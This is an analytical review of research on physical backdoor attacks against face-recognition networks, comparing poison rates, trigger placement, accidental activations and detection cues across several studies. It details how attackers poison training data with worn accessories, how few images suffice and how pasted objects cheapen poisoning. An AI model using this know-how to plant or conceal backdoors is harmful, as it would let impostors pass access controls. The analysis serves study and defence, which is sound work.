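The researchers also changed the training settings. In the first version they tuned them separately for each object, using 500 passes through the data for the earrings and 150 for everything else. In 2021 they chose one learning rate (how far each training step changes the network's numbers) for each network, searching for rates at which training worked reliably for all the objects. A real attacker has no control over this choice, but the group found that training at the rates that suited the clean photographs also planted the backdoor. An owner who tunes the model for accuracy would therefore probably plant it unintentionally.

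The larger change was in emphasis. The first version gave a full section to objects that set off the backdoor by accident, a serious practical problem for an attacker, and the 2021 version moved this to the supplement. The first version reported that poor image quality weakened most of the objects, whereas the second stressed that the attacks still worked on poor images. The 2021 version also dropped a test of lighting levels, which had made little difference, and a method for finding poisoned data that had worked on every dataset the group tried. It no longer listed the study's limitations, including its restriction to face recognition and the difficulty of collecting photographs during the COVID-19 pandemic. It added results on more networks and a small test on everyday objects, such as mugs and backpacks, with a smiley sticker as the trigger. Yao's dissertation, dated August 2020, still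 follows the order of the first version, so the group probably rewrote the study after that.

The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because they answer different questions. In June 2020, the group asked whether attacks with real objects are as easy as papers on digital triggers had suggested. Someone who picks an accessory without testing it may well choose earrings and fail, or choose a bandana and find that hats also set off the backdoor. In 2021, the group asked whether a careful attacker can succeed, and one who picks sunglasses and poisons a quarter of the data evidently can, at least with a ten-person classifier. The table supports the second conclusion but gives no reason to discard the first, since the 2021 supplement still reports accidental activations.

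### People the model has not seen in the object

In all of these tests, the people wearing the object also wear it in the poisoned training data. For each target, the training set contains about 14 photographs of each volunteer in the sunglasses, all labeled as the target. A network could fit them by learning that anyone in these sunglasses is the target. It could also learn ten narrower rules, one for each volunteer's face with the sunglasses, and still score 100% on new photographs of the same ten people. The general rule is simpler, and training may well produce it, but this experiment can't show which the network learned.

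The small standard deviations measure how the result varied between targets, so they don't show how it would vary between wearers. The same ten volunteers wore the objects for every target. They were also the wearers in the video test, which changed the setting, and in the test with 65 public figures. When the group enlarged the model to as many as 500 names, the sunglasses and bandana stayed above 95%. The group describes the method as similar to the one used with the public figures, so the wearers were probably the same ten people there too.

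At Berkeley, Chen and colleagues did measure success with new wearers, and their results varied far more than those in Chicago. Unfamiliar faces may explain part of the gap, but other differences may also have contributed. The Berkeley model covered many more identities, and its predictions had to reach a minimum probability. Poisoned images made up a tiny fraction of its training data, and some of the test photographs showed the glasses almost from the side.

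How much this matters depends on who the attacker is. The Chicago figures apply to an employee whose own photographs in the sunglasses are in the training set. They don't cover an accomplice who joins the company later, or a stranger at the door. A stranger might even have an advantage, because a closed-set model has no correct name for them that could compete with the target's. But the network was not trained on that face in any sunglasses, and no result from Chicago shows how it would classify the stranger.

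Dao and colleagues later collected 9,790 photographs of people with seven kinds of trigger, several times as many photographs as the Chicago group had. They trained on 100 identities, but again only ten people wore the objects. They argue that a physical trigger changes in shape, position and lighting from one picture to the next, so a successful backdoor has to generalise beyond a memorised pattern. Their attack is designed for one chosen wearer, such as an employee whom the model should mistake for the chief executive, so its success wouldn't show that the object works when anyone else wears it.

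The Chicago group could have tested new wearers without taking more photographs, by training each model on poisoned images of nine volunteers and testing it on the tenth. They could have run each test first with the tenth person's ordinary photographs in the training set, to represent a colleague, and then without them, to represent a stranger. Because the sample is only ten people, the 95% confidence interval for the share of people on whom the sunglasses work would run from 69% to 100% even if they worked on all ten.

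## 2020 to 2021: why the position on the face mattered

Earrings were the only trigger that clearly failed in the Chicago study, and the researchers tested three possible reasons in turn: the pretrained network, the way earrings move and disappear behind hair, and their position at the edge of the face. They concluded that position was the cause, and the 2021 version says that "triggers fail when they are not located on the face". Most of their results fit this claim, but some of their figures and several experiments by other groups do not.

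### A bias in the pretrained network

Wenger and colleagues had started from a single pretrained network, VGG-Face, whose particular training might have made it insensitive to earrings. To check, they built four others, using two designs and three large collections of face photographs, and repeated the attack with some of the objects. The earrings still had average attack success rates of only 70–77%, with clean accuracies of 72–83%, compared with 93% and 99% for the sunglasses.

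The group concluded that the original network wasn't the cause. This conclusion holds for that network, but the four replacements were also trained to recognise faces, so the test can't show whether such training generally makes networks ignore ears. The gap between earrings and other objects was also less clear here than in the main experiment. The white sticker had the same attack success rate as the black earrings, and the dots had slightly lower clean accuracy than the yellow earrings.

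### Earrings that move or disappear

Earrings swing, and hair or a turn of the head can hide them. If they look different in every training photograph, or are missing from some, the network may have too little to learn from. To remove this variation, the researchers used software to paste identical earrings into the pictures. The attack should have worked better if inconsistency had been the problem, but it did worse than with real earrings, with a success rate of 41.0% and a clean accuracy of 85.1%.

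This makes inconsistency an unlikely main cause. The photographs with real earrings may also differ from the ordinary ones in other ways. For example, people who put on earrings for a picture may tuck their hair back, and the light may have changed since the previous picture. A network can learn these differences along with the earrings or instead of them, but pasting earrings into an ordinary photograph doesn't reproduce the differences. They may therefore explain some of the success of the real earrings. Photographs of the same people with their hair tucked back and no earrings would help to settle this.

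### Class activation maps

The group then looked at which parts of a photograph the network relied on, using class activation maps. Towards its end, a network of this kind produces a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, each of which records how strongly one learned feature appears at each place in the picture. Let $f_k(i,j)$ be the value of feature map $k$ at position $(i,j)$. ResNet50 and DenseNet average each map over its $N$ positions, multiply the average by a weight $w_k^c$ for each name $c$, and add up the results. Leaving out a constant, the score for a name is

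$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i,j} f_k(i,j) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j), \qquad M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(i,j)$$

The grid $M_c$ is the class activation map for that name. The score is the average of the map, so a high value at one position means that this part of the picture raised the score. Researchers usually lay the map over the photograph as a heat map.

Part of the map can have a low value because the features that respond there have little weight, or because no feature responds there. Suppose one feature responds to eyes and has a weight of 2 for the target's name, while another responds to shiny metal and has a weight of 0.1. If both have a value of 5 where they appear, the eyes contribute 10 to the map and an earring contributes only 0.5, even though the network detects both equally strongly. Training on poisoned photographs can raise a feature's weight, so if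 the ears still have low values after training, the frozen layers may carry little information about earrings.

VGG16 has no averaging step of this kind, so the original method requires changing the network. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) points out that such changes reduce accuracy. It uses a later method, Grad-CAM, which leaves the network as it is and calculates each feature map's weight from how much the score would change if that map changed.

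In the model with the earring backdoor, the maps were highest over the facial features, whether or not the person was wearing earrings. Wenger and colleagues saw similar patterns in their other models, with and without backdoors. The maps support the idea that these networks rely mainly on the face, but they show location only roughly. In VGG16, the last convolutional layer has a grid of 14 by 14 cells, and each cell's value can depend on a square 196 pixels wide in a photograph 224 pixels wide. Moving the objects tests the idea more directly.

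### Moving the objects

The researchers used editing software to place the black earring at various angles and distances from the centre of the face. For each position, they trained three new models with different targets. The average attack success rate fell as the earring moved away from the centre.

They also compared earrings, sunglasses and the bandana in two positions each, again training new models every time. They moved the earring digitally to the middle of the face, and they moved the sunglasses and bandana to the neck. The figures are percentages:

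| Network | Object | On face: clean | On face: attack | Off face: clean | Off face: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Earrings | 100 | 99 | 91 | 69 |
| VGG16 | Bandana | 100 | 98 | 93 | 72 |
| VGG16 | Sunglasses | 100 | 99 | 90 | 81 |
| ResNet50 | Earrings | 85 | 98 | 88 | 58 |
| ResNet50 | Bandana | 100 | 99 | 66 | 88 |
| ResNet50 | Sunglasses | 100 | 100 | 78 | 73 |
| DenseNet | Earrings | 93 | 100 | 63 | 86 |
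| DenseNet | Bandana | 94 | 98 | 64 | 95 |
| DenseNet | Sunglasses | 98 | 95 | 82 | 100 |

On VGG16, an earring in the middle of the face works as well as sunglasses, so earrings are neither too small nor too plain to serve as a trigger. Sunglasses and bandanas work almost perfectly in their usual place but do much worse at the neck. An attacker would not wear an earring in the middle of the face in practice, but the test separates the effect of the object from the effect of its position, which photographs of people wearing accessories in their usual places can't do.

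These findings depend on photographs taken mostly from the front, where the middle of the face is also roughly the middle of the picture. In a side view, the ear is closer to the middle of the head. The relocation tests can't show whether an earring would work better from that angle.

### The exceptions on DenseNet

Wenger and colleagues write that the other two networks led to similar conclusions. The attack success rates on DenseNet are hard to reconcile with that. Sunglasses worked every time at the neck, compared with 95% of the time on the face, and the bandana's success rate fell by only three percentage points when it was moved to the neck. On ResNet50, the bandana still worked 88% of the time at the neck.

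These models chose the target much more often when the accessory was present, so their high rates didn't come from classifying nearly everyone as the target. The calculation used earlier for DenseNet's ordinary earrings shows that the model with the off-face sunglasses classified at most 28% of photographs without sunglasses as the target, compared with 100% of those with them. For the off-face bandana, the figures are at most 46% without it and 95% with it.

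DenseNet was therefore responding to the objects at the neck, or to something else those photographs had in common. In the group's main example of a failed trigger, VGG16 likewise responded to ordinary earrings, or to something else the photographs with earrings had in common. It classified 69% of those photographs as the target, compared with at most 19% of photographs without earrings.

More accurately, moving an object off the face harmed the attack by lowering attack success, clean accuracy or both. Clean accuracy fell in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception was the earring on ResNet50, where clean accuracy was 85% with the earring in the middle of the face and 88% with it at the ear. DenseNet with the off-face sunglasses misidentified 18% of ordinary photographs, so it would probably fail its owner's first test, however well the trigger worked.

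### Why ordinary photographs suffer

A trigger that the network barely detects can cause mistakes on photographs without it, though the reason isn't obvious. In the Chicago training set, a typical volunteer has about 43 clean photographs labeled with their own name and about 14 poisoned ones labeled with the target's. If the network couldn't detect the object at all, and the two kinds of photograph were otherwise alike, the most accurate probabilities it could give would be 43/57, or 75%, for the person's own name and 25% for the target's. The person's own name would still rank first every time, so the backdoor would fail completely and clean accuracy would stay near 100%.

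Wenger and colleagues suggest that because the network can make little use of the earrings, it associates the target with facial features that happen to appear in the poisoned photographs, possibly an expression or an angle of the head. When the same features appear in a clean photograph, the network gives the target's name. With sunglasses on the face, the network can predict the wrong labels from the object itself, so it is less likely to rely on anything else.

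As evidence, the group plotted which names the model gave when it misidentified clean photographs, for five different targets. The wrong name tended to be the target's, as this explanation predicts. The explanation also fits their finding that clean accuracy fell steeply as the poison rate rose when earrings were the trigger.

However, about a third of all the training photographs are labelled with the target's name, so a network may favour that name when its prediction is uncertain for whatever reason, which would produce the same pattern of mistakes. One could distinguish the two explanations by checking whether the misidentified clean photographs resemble the poisoned ones in pose or expression more than the correctly identified clean ones do.

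### Does the rule hold for other models?

All the models in the relocation tests started from networks trained on faces and kept most of their layers frozen. In large portrait collections, people wear different earrings from one picture to the next, or none, so earrings are of little use in identifying them and the networks probably retain little information about them. The rule may therefore apply only to this kind of model.

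Even with transfer learning, some triggers off the face work well. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), which shares three authors with the Chicago study, describes a backdoored VGG-Face model adapted to recognise 65 public figures. The trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner, covering about 1% of the picture, and the researchers chose that position to avoid covering the face. The trigger worked 97.03% of the time. On images without it, the model's accuracy was 95.69%, compared with 98.31% for a model with no backdoor.

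This model differed from the Chicago ones in two ways that may have helped the trigger work. The square is bright, identical in every picture and always in the same corner, whereas an earring moves around the frame with the wearer's head. The researchers also retrained the last four layers, while the Chicago group retrained only the last two in VGG16. If we count only layers with adjustable weights, the last four include VGG16's first fully connected layer, which has separate weights for each position in the final grid. Retraining that layer could let the network learn to use one corner, even if that corner previously had little effect on its output.

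Within the face, position seems to matter much less. In *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World*, Xue, He and colleagues (2021) stuck a real black square, 6 centimetres wide, on an attacker's forehead or chin. They retrained the last three layers of VGG-Face on 100 people. Under simple conditions, the square worked 91% of the time on the forehead and 87% on the chin. With 20 photographs for each setting, the gap is less than one photograph per test. A square that size covers much of the forehead or chin, though, and position might matter more for a small object.

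The Chicago group trained a new model each time they moved an object. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020), a digital trigger was instead moved after training, and a shift of two or three pixels, less than a tenth of the image size, cut attack success from 100% to below 50%. If networks are as sensitive to the position of worn objects, an earring that hangs in a different part of each picture would be harder to learn than its size suggests.

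### Hats and bow ties

The strongest evidence against a general rule about position comes from models trained on poisoned data without a frozen face network. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2021) trained DeepID on 1,283 people from the YouTube collection, as the Berkeley group had. They trained a separate model for each of 50 trigger objects, including hats and bow ties as well as sunglasses, masks and false moustaches. On average, the attacks succeeded 99.19% of the time, and clean accuracy was 98.34%, slightly above the 97.86% of a clean model.

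Their appendix gives the lowest figures but doesn't break the results down by object. No trigger had a success rate below 87.24%, and no model had a clean accuracy below 96.55%, so both limits apply to every hat and bow tie. The high average also limits how badly one type of object could have done. If ten of the 50 objects were bow ties and accounted for all the failures, bow ties would still have averaged about 96%. On VGG16, by contrast, sunglasses at the neck had an attack success rate of 81% and a clean accuracy of 90%.

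Raj and colleagues also trained ten models to respond only when two objects appeared together, such as a red hat and a blue bow tie. The attack worked 99.95% of the time with both objects and 1.2% of the time with only one. The network must have used the bow tie in any pair that included one, because the other object alone rarely set off the backdoor.

Training method is a plausible reason the results differ from those of the Chicago study. When every layer can change, the network can develop a feature for bow ties if that helps it fit the poisoned labels. But the two studies differ in many other ways. For example, Raj and colleagues added 500 poisoned images per trigger, which would make up about half the pictures under an average target's name.

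The objects were also larger than earrings. Abad and colleagues tested digital triggers on handwritten digits and everyday objects under transfer learning, and found that trigger size mattered more than the poison rate. Size alone can't explain the Chicago results, because the small earring worked in the middle of the face and the large sunglasses did worse at the neck. But it may help explain why hats and bow ties succeeded where earrings had failed, since a larger object can partly make up for a poor position.

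Raj and colleagues also pasted every object into the training and test pictures instead of photographing people in real hats or bow ties. On aligned photographs, a pasted bow tie can sit in nearly the same place every time, which probably made the attack easier. However, earrings still failed as a trigger when they were pasted in for the Chicago experiments, where most of the network was frozen.

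The training method seems the most likely of these explanations, because it accounts for both the Chicago failures and the success of objects away from the face. Researchers could test this directly by adding the Chicago earring photographs to a large collection of faces and training the same network twice, once from scratch and once with its early layers frozen. None of these studies made that comparison.

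In deployed systems, the detector crops each photograph around the face, and a tight crop can remove a bow tie or a pair of sunglasses hanging from a collar. An object outside the crop can't set off the backdoor, however the owner trained the model.

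## 2020 to 2021: similar accessories that set off the backdoor by accident

In the Chicago tests, the bandana set off its backdoor in 98–99% of photographs. Hats and headbands often set it off too, although the attacker's pictures contained neither. Cases in which an object other than the intended trigger makes the model name the target are called false activations here; Wenger and colleagues call them false positives. They were much less common with the sunglasses backdoor, a difference the group traced to three volunteers who wore eyeglasses.

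### Why an everyday object makes an imprecise trigger

An attacker who poisons a training set with pictures of one bandana wants the network to link that bandana to the target. But if nobody in the set wears a cap, a headband or a different bandana, the network can fit every label equally well by learning the bandana's pattern, "cloth on the head" or "something across the forehead". These rules give different results only on pictures the network hasn't seen.

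Something that resembles a digital trigger can also set off a backdoor by accident, but this seldom happens because few photographs contain a small white square in the bottom right corner. Accidents are more likely with worn triggers because many photographs contain accessories such as hats.

Real objects look different from one picture to the next, as Dao and colleagues point out, so the network has to recognize a trigger despite some variation. But a network that still responds to a bandana when it is crumpled, tilted or badly lit has learned to ignore many of the details that distinguish it from a headband. An attacker can therefore expect some conflict between making a trigger reliable and keeping similar accessories from setting off the backdoor.

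### Twenty-six other accessories

To measure the problem, Wenger and colleagues photographed volunteers in 26 common accessories. Most were headbands, hats, eyeglasses, masks and scarves in various colours, with a few others, such as a necklace. They ran the pictures through the models with a bandana or sunglasses backdoor and counted how often each accessory set it off. They chose these two triggers because both worked well and resemble things that many people wear.

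More than half of the 26 accessories set off the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time, and hats and headbands had especially high rates. The sunglasses backdoor had an average rate of only 20%. In a later test, 14 of 15 other pairs of sunglasses never set it off, although one might expect them to do so most often.

The researchers probably didn't count pictures of the target as activations, so the 20% doesn't include the 10% baseline that inflates the attack success rates. If they had counted those pictures, the rates of zero would have been higher whenever a model correctly recognised the target in the new sunglasses.

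Some of the 20% may be unrelated to the backdoor. A closed-set model has to choose one of ten names even for a person whose mask hides half their face. If it failed to recognise anyone in a mask and picked one of the nine wrong names at random, it would name the target 11% of the time. The actual rate might be higher, because about a third of the training pictures are labelled with the target's name. Testing the same 26 accessories on a model without a backdoor would have shown how much of the 20% is ordinary error, but the group report no such test. Random error can't explain rates above 50%, so the bandana result is much stronger evidence of the backdoor.

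### Three volunteers who wore eyeglasses

Three of the ten volunteers wore eyeglasses in their clean photographs. Wenger and colleagues suspected that this explained the low rate for the sunglasses backdoor, so they removed them from the data and trained new models on the other seven volunteers. All 15 pairs of sunglasses then set off the backdoor every time, and the average rate for the 26 other accessories rose above 50%.

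One can see why by listing some rules the network might learn and counting the clean training pictures each would get wrong. Each volunteer has about 43 such pictures. The counts below assume that the three wore their eyeglasses in all of them and that none of the three is the target.

| Possible rule | Errors with all ten people | Errors with the seven others |
|---|---|---|
| These sunglasses mean the target | 0 | 0 |
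| Any dark glasses mean the target | 0 | 0 |
| Any glasses mean the target | about 128 | 0 |
| Anything worn on the head or face means the target | about 128 | 0 |

With all ten people, the two broadest rules add heavily to the clean loss. Suppose the network gave the target a probability of 0.9 whenever it detected glasses. The correct name would get at most 0.1 on each of the 128 pictures. That would add at least 2.3 per picture to the clean loss, or about 295 in total, so training would push the network away from such a rule. Without the eyeglass wearers, every clean picture shows a face with nothing on it, so the broadest rule adds nothing to the clean loss. Many of the 26 accessories look nothing like sunglasses, so their high average suggests that the seven-person models learned something close to the broadest rule.

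The network learns to tell the trigger apart from similar objects by training on correctly labelled pictures of those objects. The similarity seems to matter, because the clean data for the bandana backdoor included the same three people wearing eyeglasses, and hats and headbands still set it off.

The table doesn't explain why 14 of the 15 other pairs had no effect on the ten-person models. Those models could have learned the rule "any dark glasses mean the target", which fits the training pictures perfectly in both cases. Perhaps the frozen layers carry little information about how dark a lens is. The network would then have had to distinguish the trigger from the volunteers' eyeglasses by other details, such as the shape of the frame, and these would also have excluded most other sunglasses. No experiment in the study tests this guess.

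Removing the three people who wore eyeglasses also left the new models with fewer names to choose from and fewer clean pictures to learn from. A better comparison would have kept all ten people and asked the three to take off their glasses, or removed three people who didn't wear any. Still, the loss of three names alone seems unlikely to have caused a jump from zero to 100% for 14 pairs of sunglasses.

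### Training against false activations

The eyeglasses were in the data by accident, but an attacker could add pictures of accessories on purpose. Wenger and colleagues photographed their volunteers in five other bandanas, in random colours and styles, and labelled each picture with the wearer's own name. They added these pictures to the training data, retrained the bandana model for every target, and retested the same 26 accessories.

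False activations fell substantially but didn't disappear. The group's *Supplementary Materials for “Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World”* charts the rate for each accessory but gives no average before or after, and describes the reduction only in words. None of the 26 accessories is listed as a bandana, which means that pictures of other bandanas made the network less likely to respond to different kinds of object. Adding correctly labelled hats and headbands might have helped more, since these caused the most false activations, but the researchers didn't try it.

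They also don't report how well the original bandana worked after the retraining, so one can't tell whether the added precision made the trigger less reliable. A network that learns to ignore five similar bandanas might also respond less to the original, particularly in poor light or from an unusual angle.

A person checking labels would find nothing wrong with the extra pictures, because each one has the right name on it. But the attacker has to get the same people to pose in several more accessories, in addition to the pictures of them wearing the trigger.

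An attacker could instead choose a more unusual trigger. One suggestion in the 2020 version of the paper is a custom-made, 3D-printed object, which few other things would resemble but which would attract attention. The attacker therefore needs an object rare enough that others won't set off the backdoor, but common enough that a guard won't find it suspicious. Wenger and colleagues add that even careful selection can't guarantee a trigger free of false activations.

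### Why the 2017 test found none

Chen and colleagues at Berkeley reported in 2017 that wrong glasses set off the backdoor 0% of the time. They thought of the trigger as a key that should stay secret like a password, so they counted an attack as successful only if wrong keys scored 0%. The Berkeley and Chicago groups mostly tested different things, so their results conflict less than they appear to. At Berkeley, the wrong keys for the glasses backdoors were other glasses. The closest Chicago test used 15 other pairs of sunglasses and all ten volunteers, and 14 of those pairs also scored 0%. Chicago's high rates came from hats and headbands, which the Berkeley group didn't test, and from models with no eyeglass wearers in their clean data.

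The Berkeley data very probably included people in glasses. Chen and colleagues don't count them, but their model covered 1,283 people filmed in ordinary videos. If only one person in twenty wore glasses, each pass through the data would contain about 5,800 correctly labelled pictures of people in glasses, compared with roughly ten poisoned ones. A network that linked all glasses to the target would misidentify the people in thousands of pictures.

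The number of people may matter mainly because a larger group is more likely to include such examples. The Chicago models achieved almost the same result with ten people, so a long list of names isn't necessary. It could still help, because a model with 1,283 names has many possible wrong answers when it misidentifies a face. The Berkeley group also used the same number of training pictures for each name, so the target's name had no advantage, whereas in Chicago the target had about four times as many as anyone else.

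The training method is a less likely explanation. The Berkeley rate stayed at 0% on VGG-Face with only the last layer retrained, so transfer learning doesn't by itself cause false activations. The pasted glasses are harder to rule out as a cause. Pasting the same flat picture on every face gives the network an exact pattern to learn, which could make the backdoor more selective than one learned from real sunglasses.

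The 0% may also be based on only a few objects. Chen and colleagues show one wrong pair of reading glasses and one wrong pair of sunglasses as examples, but don't say how many they tried. In Chicago, one pair out of 15 set off the backdoor. A test of three of those pairs, picked at random, would have missed that pair 80% of the time.

Wenger and colleagues could have distinguished between some of these explanations. They put the bandana backdoor into models that recognize 75 people and models that recognize up to 500, but they report no false activation rates for either. If hats set off the backdoor just as often in a model of 500 people, many of whom wore hats in their clean pictures, that would be evidence against the explanation based on clean examples.

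### Discovery by the owner, and harm to other people

A false activation can expose the backdoor before the attacker uses it. Wenger and colleagues warn that the model's owner might become suspicious as early as training or validation. Whether this happens depends on the test photographs. The VGG16 model with the bandana backdoor had 100% clean accuracy because nobody in the clean photographs wore anything resembling a bandana. An owner who tests only on photographs of bare-headed staff would see the same perfect score.

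Suppose an owner tests a model that recognizes ten people on 1,000 pictures, 50 of which show hats or headbands, and half of those 50 set off the backdoor. If the model makes no other mistakes, its accuracy is 97.5%, which may not worry the owner. But the model gives the same wrong name all 25 times. An ordinary model with the same accuracy would usually spread its errors over several names, so the owner can learn much more by counting the wrong answers for each name than by looking at the overall score. Defenders can also search for suspicious accessories automatically, as Raj and colleagues did.

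Such a pattern can arise without tampering. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which describes a US government research programme on detecting backdoors, warns that clean models can learn accidental associations that look like backdoors, and that these often led the programme's detectors to flag models nobody had poisoned. If one employee wears a cap in every training picture and nobody else wears one, a clean model may link caps to that employee. The model's owner can check the training pictures labelled with that employee's name. The association is probably innocent if they show the employee in a cap, but if they show other people in bandanas, someone has mislabelled them.

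Until somebody checks, the errors affect people who know nothing about the backdoor. The system might mistake an employee in a woolly hat for a colleague and keep the door shut because the colleague has no access to that room. If the door does open, the entry log shows the colleague entering at a time when they were somewhere else. If the attacker chose a target with wide access, a hat could let people into rooms they have no permission to enter.

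The Chicago rates may overstate how often an accessory such as a hat would accidentally set off the backdoor when worn by people who had not posed for the poisoned data. The volunteers who wore the 26 accessories were apparently the same ones who had posed wearing the trigger for that data.

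## 2021 to 2024: how many poisoned photographs are needed, and of what kind

Chen and colleagues at Berkeley planted their glasses backdoor in 2017 by poisoning about 0.01% of the training data. The Chicago group poisoned 25% for its main results in 2021. That is about 2,600 times the Berkeley rate, but it took only about 143 poisoned photographs, compared with 57 at Berkeley. The rates differ mostly because the Berkeley group had about 600,000 clean images and the Chicago group had a few hundred.

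### What the percentage is a percentage of

Some papers report poisoned images as a share of the whole training set, and others as a share of the target class, meaning the images labeled as the target. *Narcissus*, a 2023 paper by Zeng and colleagues about a backdoor that doesn't involve accessories, reports both for a single attack, as less than 0.5% of the target class and 0.05% of the full training set. The first percentage is ten times the second, as it would be in a training set with ten classes of equal size.

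The table compares the main accessory experiments. The shares of the target's folder are estimates that assume the target had an average number of clean pictures, except in the last row, where everyone had 100.

| Experiment | Poisoned images | Share of all images | Share of the target's folder | Layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley 2017, DeepID | 57 | 0.0095% | about 11% | all |
| Berkeley 2017, VGG-Face | 230 | 0.04% | about 33% | last one |
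| Chicago 2020, lowest rate reported as sufficient | about 36 | 10% | about 53% | last two |
| Chicago 2021, main results | about 143 | 25% | about 77% | last two |
| Xue and colleagues 2021 | 50 | 0.5% | 33% | last three |

Three of these attacks succeeded at least about 90% of the time on ordinary photographs with 36, 50 and 57 poisoned images, although their poison rates were 10%, 0.5% and 0.0095%. The counts are so close partly by luck, since the tests differed in almost everything else. Still, "a few dozen photographs" summarizes what the attacks needed much better than any of the percentages.

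The size of the clean set matters little because a clean picture weakens the backdoor only if it shows the trigger, or something like it, and is labeled as someone other than the target. Another 100,000 faces without accessories would lower the poison rate but would not train the network to stop associating the trigger glasses with the target. They would also make poisoned images rarer in each training step, but training goes through the data many times. In the experiment by Xue and colleagues, 30 passes over 50 poisoned images showed the network a poisoned image 1,500 times.

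The share of poisoned photographs in the target's folder matters to anyone checking the data by hand. About one picture in nine in that folder showed somebody else in the Berkeley experiment, and most of them did in the Chicago experiment.

The number of retrained layers affects how many poisoned images the attack needs. With the pasted sunglasses, the Berkeley group needed two to four times as many when they retrained only the last layer of a pretrained network. Most layers of the Chicago models were also frozen, but the attack still needed few poisoned photographs, perhaps because the models had only ten names to learn and the same ten people wore the objects in training and testing.

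### The Chicago curves

Wenger and colleagues trained models at a range of poison rates to see how attack success rose. For objects worn on the face, success levelled off once the rate reached 15–25%, or about 76 to 143 poisoned photographs alongside 428 clean ones. Earrings remained less effective, with attack success of only about 80% even at a 40% poison rate.

In the Chicago design, raising the poison rate can increase attack success even if the network barely detects the object. All ten volunteers posed in the earrings, so a network that couldn't detect them would favour each person's own name over the target's by 75 to 25 at the 25% poison rate, but by only 60 to 40 at the 40% rate, where a slight resemblance to the poisoned pictures could change the prediction. The earrings' success rate rose from 69% on VGG16 at the 25% rate to 80%, and some of that rise may therefore come from the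 labels rather than from the earrings. Above 50%, a network that couldn't detect earrings at all would still predict the target for everyone, so the attack would count as successful but be useless because the earrings would make no difference.

The first version of the study, from June 2020, used a poisoning rate of 30% for all nine objects because the group found that it gave the best overall performance. But 10% was enough for the on-face objects. At that rate, the sticker, bandana and sunglasses reached more than 95% attack success with clean accuracy above 97%, and the dots and tattoos did as well as they did at 30%. Only the earrings needed 30%, along with a long search for training settings.

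The group's small test put a smiley sticker on mugs, backpacks and other everyday objects, and its results levelled off at an even lower poisoning rate. Both scores settled at around 90% once the rate passed 5%, which would be about 57 poisoned pictures if all 1,080 clean pictures were used in training.

### A worked example

The first version gives enough detail to turn its 30% into a count. The main set contained 40 clean photographs of each volunteer, or 400 in all, and the group used 80% of them, 320, for training. The number of poisoned photographs $m$ then has to satisfy

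$$\frac{m}{320+m} = 0.3, \qquad m = \frac{0.3 \times 320}{0.7} \approx 137$$

With about 32 clean training pictures of the target, the 137 poisoned ones make up about 81% of that person's folder.

The main set also had 144 photographs of each volunteer wearing the nine objects, or 1,440 in all. The paper doesn't give the number for each object, but if the group split the photographs evenly, each object had 160. Training used 137, which would leave about 23 for the test, or roughly two of each volunteer.

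With 23 test photographs, each one changes the measured success rate by more than four percentage points. If the attack worked on all 23, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from 85% to 100%, even if we treated the photographs as independent. Averaging over ten targets adds less precision than it appears to, because the wearers are the same for every target. A difference such as 95% versus 98% between two objects in the first version therefore means very little, but the gap between 70% for earrings and more than 95% for sunglasses is too large for one or two photographs to explain.

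The 2021 tests probably used more pictures of each object than the first version did. For poisoned photographs to make up 40% of a training set with 320 clean ones, the group would have needed 213 pictures of people in earrings, more than the 160 estimated for the first version. The group must have had more earring photographs by then or trained on fewer clean ones.

### Attackers who control less of the data

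In the main experiments, the attacker can mislabel pictures of everyone the model is trained to recognize. A contributor to a real dataset would more likely control the pictures of only some of the people in it. To test this more limited attack, Wenger and colleagues added 65 public figures whose pictures the attacker can't tamper with, so the attacker controls the pictures of ten of the 75 people.

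In the 2021 version, the sunglasses still had 100% attack success, but the white tape fell to 68%, compared with 98% on VGG16 in the main experiment. The first version had run much the same test on all nine objects, with five targets chosen at random:

| Object | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy, volunteers (%) | Clean accuracy, public figures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandana | 97.7 ± 2.9 | 99.0 | 96.8 |
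| Tattoo, outline | 95.7 ± 2.7 | 94.4 | 96.5 |
| Tattoo, filled in | 91.7 ± 6.7 | 97.8 | 96.7 |
| Sunglasses | 91.2 ± 8.5 | 98.8 | 96.7 |
| Dots | 84.3 ± 2.8 | 95.8 | 96.2 |
| Sticker | 72.9 ± 11.5 | 96.3 | 95.9 |
| Yellow earrings | 64.4 ± 12.1 | 82.7 | 96.5 |
| Sparkly earrings | 63.7 ± 4.8 | 79.8 | 96.5 |
| Black earrings | 51.2 ± 6.5 | 91.2 | 96.8 |

Partial control weakened the sticker and earrings most and hardly affected the bandana. Some of the loss may come from the training settings, which the group didn't tune for the larger model because of the computation required.

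The last two columns show that the model recognised the public figures almost equally well whatever the trigger was, but with the sparkly earrings it misidentified a fifth of the volunteers' ordinary photographs. This fits the group's explanation that the network links the target to features of the faces in the poisoned pictures, since only the volunteers' faces appear there. Partial control can therefore hide a poor trigger. If the owner tested every person equally often, the overall accuracy would be about 94% with the sparkly earrings, against 97% with the sunglasses. In a ten-person model containing only volunteers, the overall accuracy with the earrings would be 80%.

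The sunglasses and bandana also stayed above 95% in models trained to recognize up to 500 people, so adding people doesn't by itself defeat the attack. But Wenger and colleagues retrained five layers of these models instead of two, which may have offset the effect of the additional people. The supplement doesn't give a poison rate for these models, so their results can't be placed on the curves.

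The need for people to pose with the accessory also limits an attacker. The group photographed the sunglasses and other objects against a blank background, cut them out with software and pasted them onto ordinary pictures of the volunteers. They trained on these edited pictures and tested on photographs of people wearing the real objects. They conclude that pasted objects can replace real photographs in training, with the sunglasses and the bandana as examples. If so, the attacker needs one picture of the accessory and some ordinary pictures of faces, and can make each extra poisoned image with almost no effort. The number of poisoned images then matters mainly because more images are easier to notice.

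The result goes beyond that of the Berkeley group, whose faint version of the attack needed both real and edited images. The Chicago group's edited images showed the accessories at full strength, on the same ten people who later wore the real ones, which made it easier for the attack to carry over from pasted to real sunglasses.

### Imitating the camera during training

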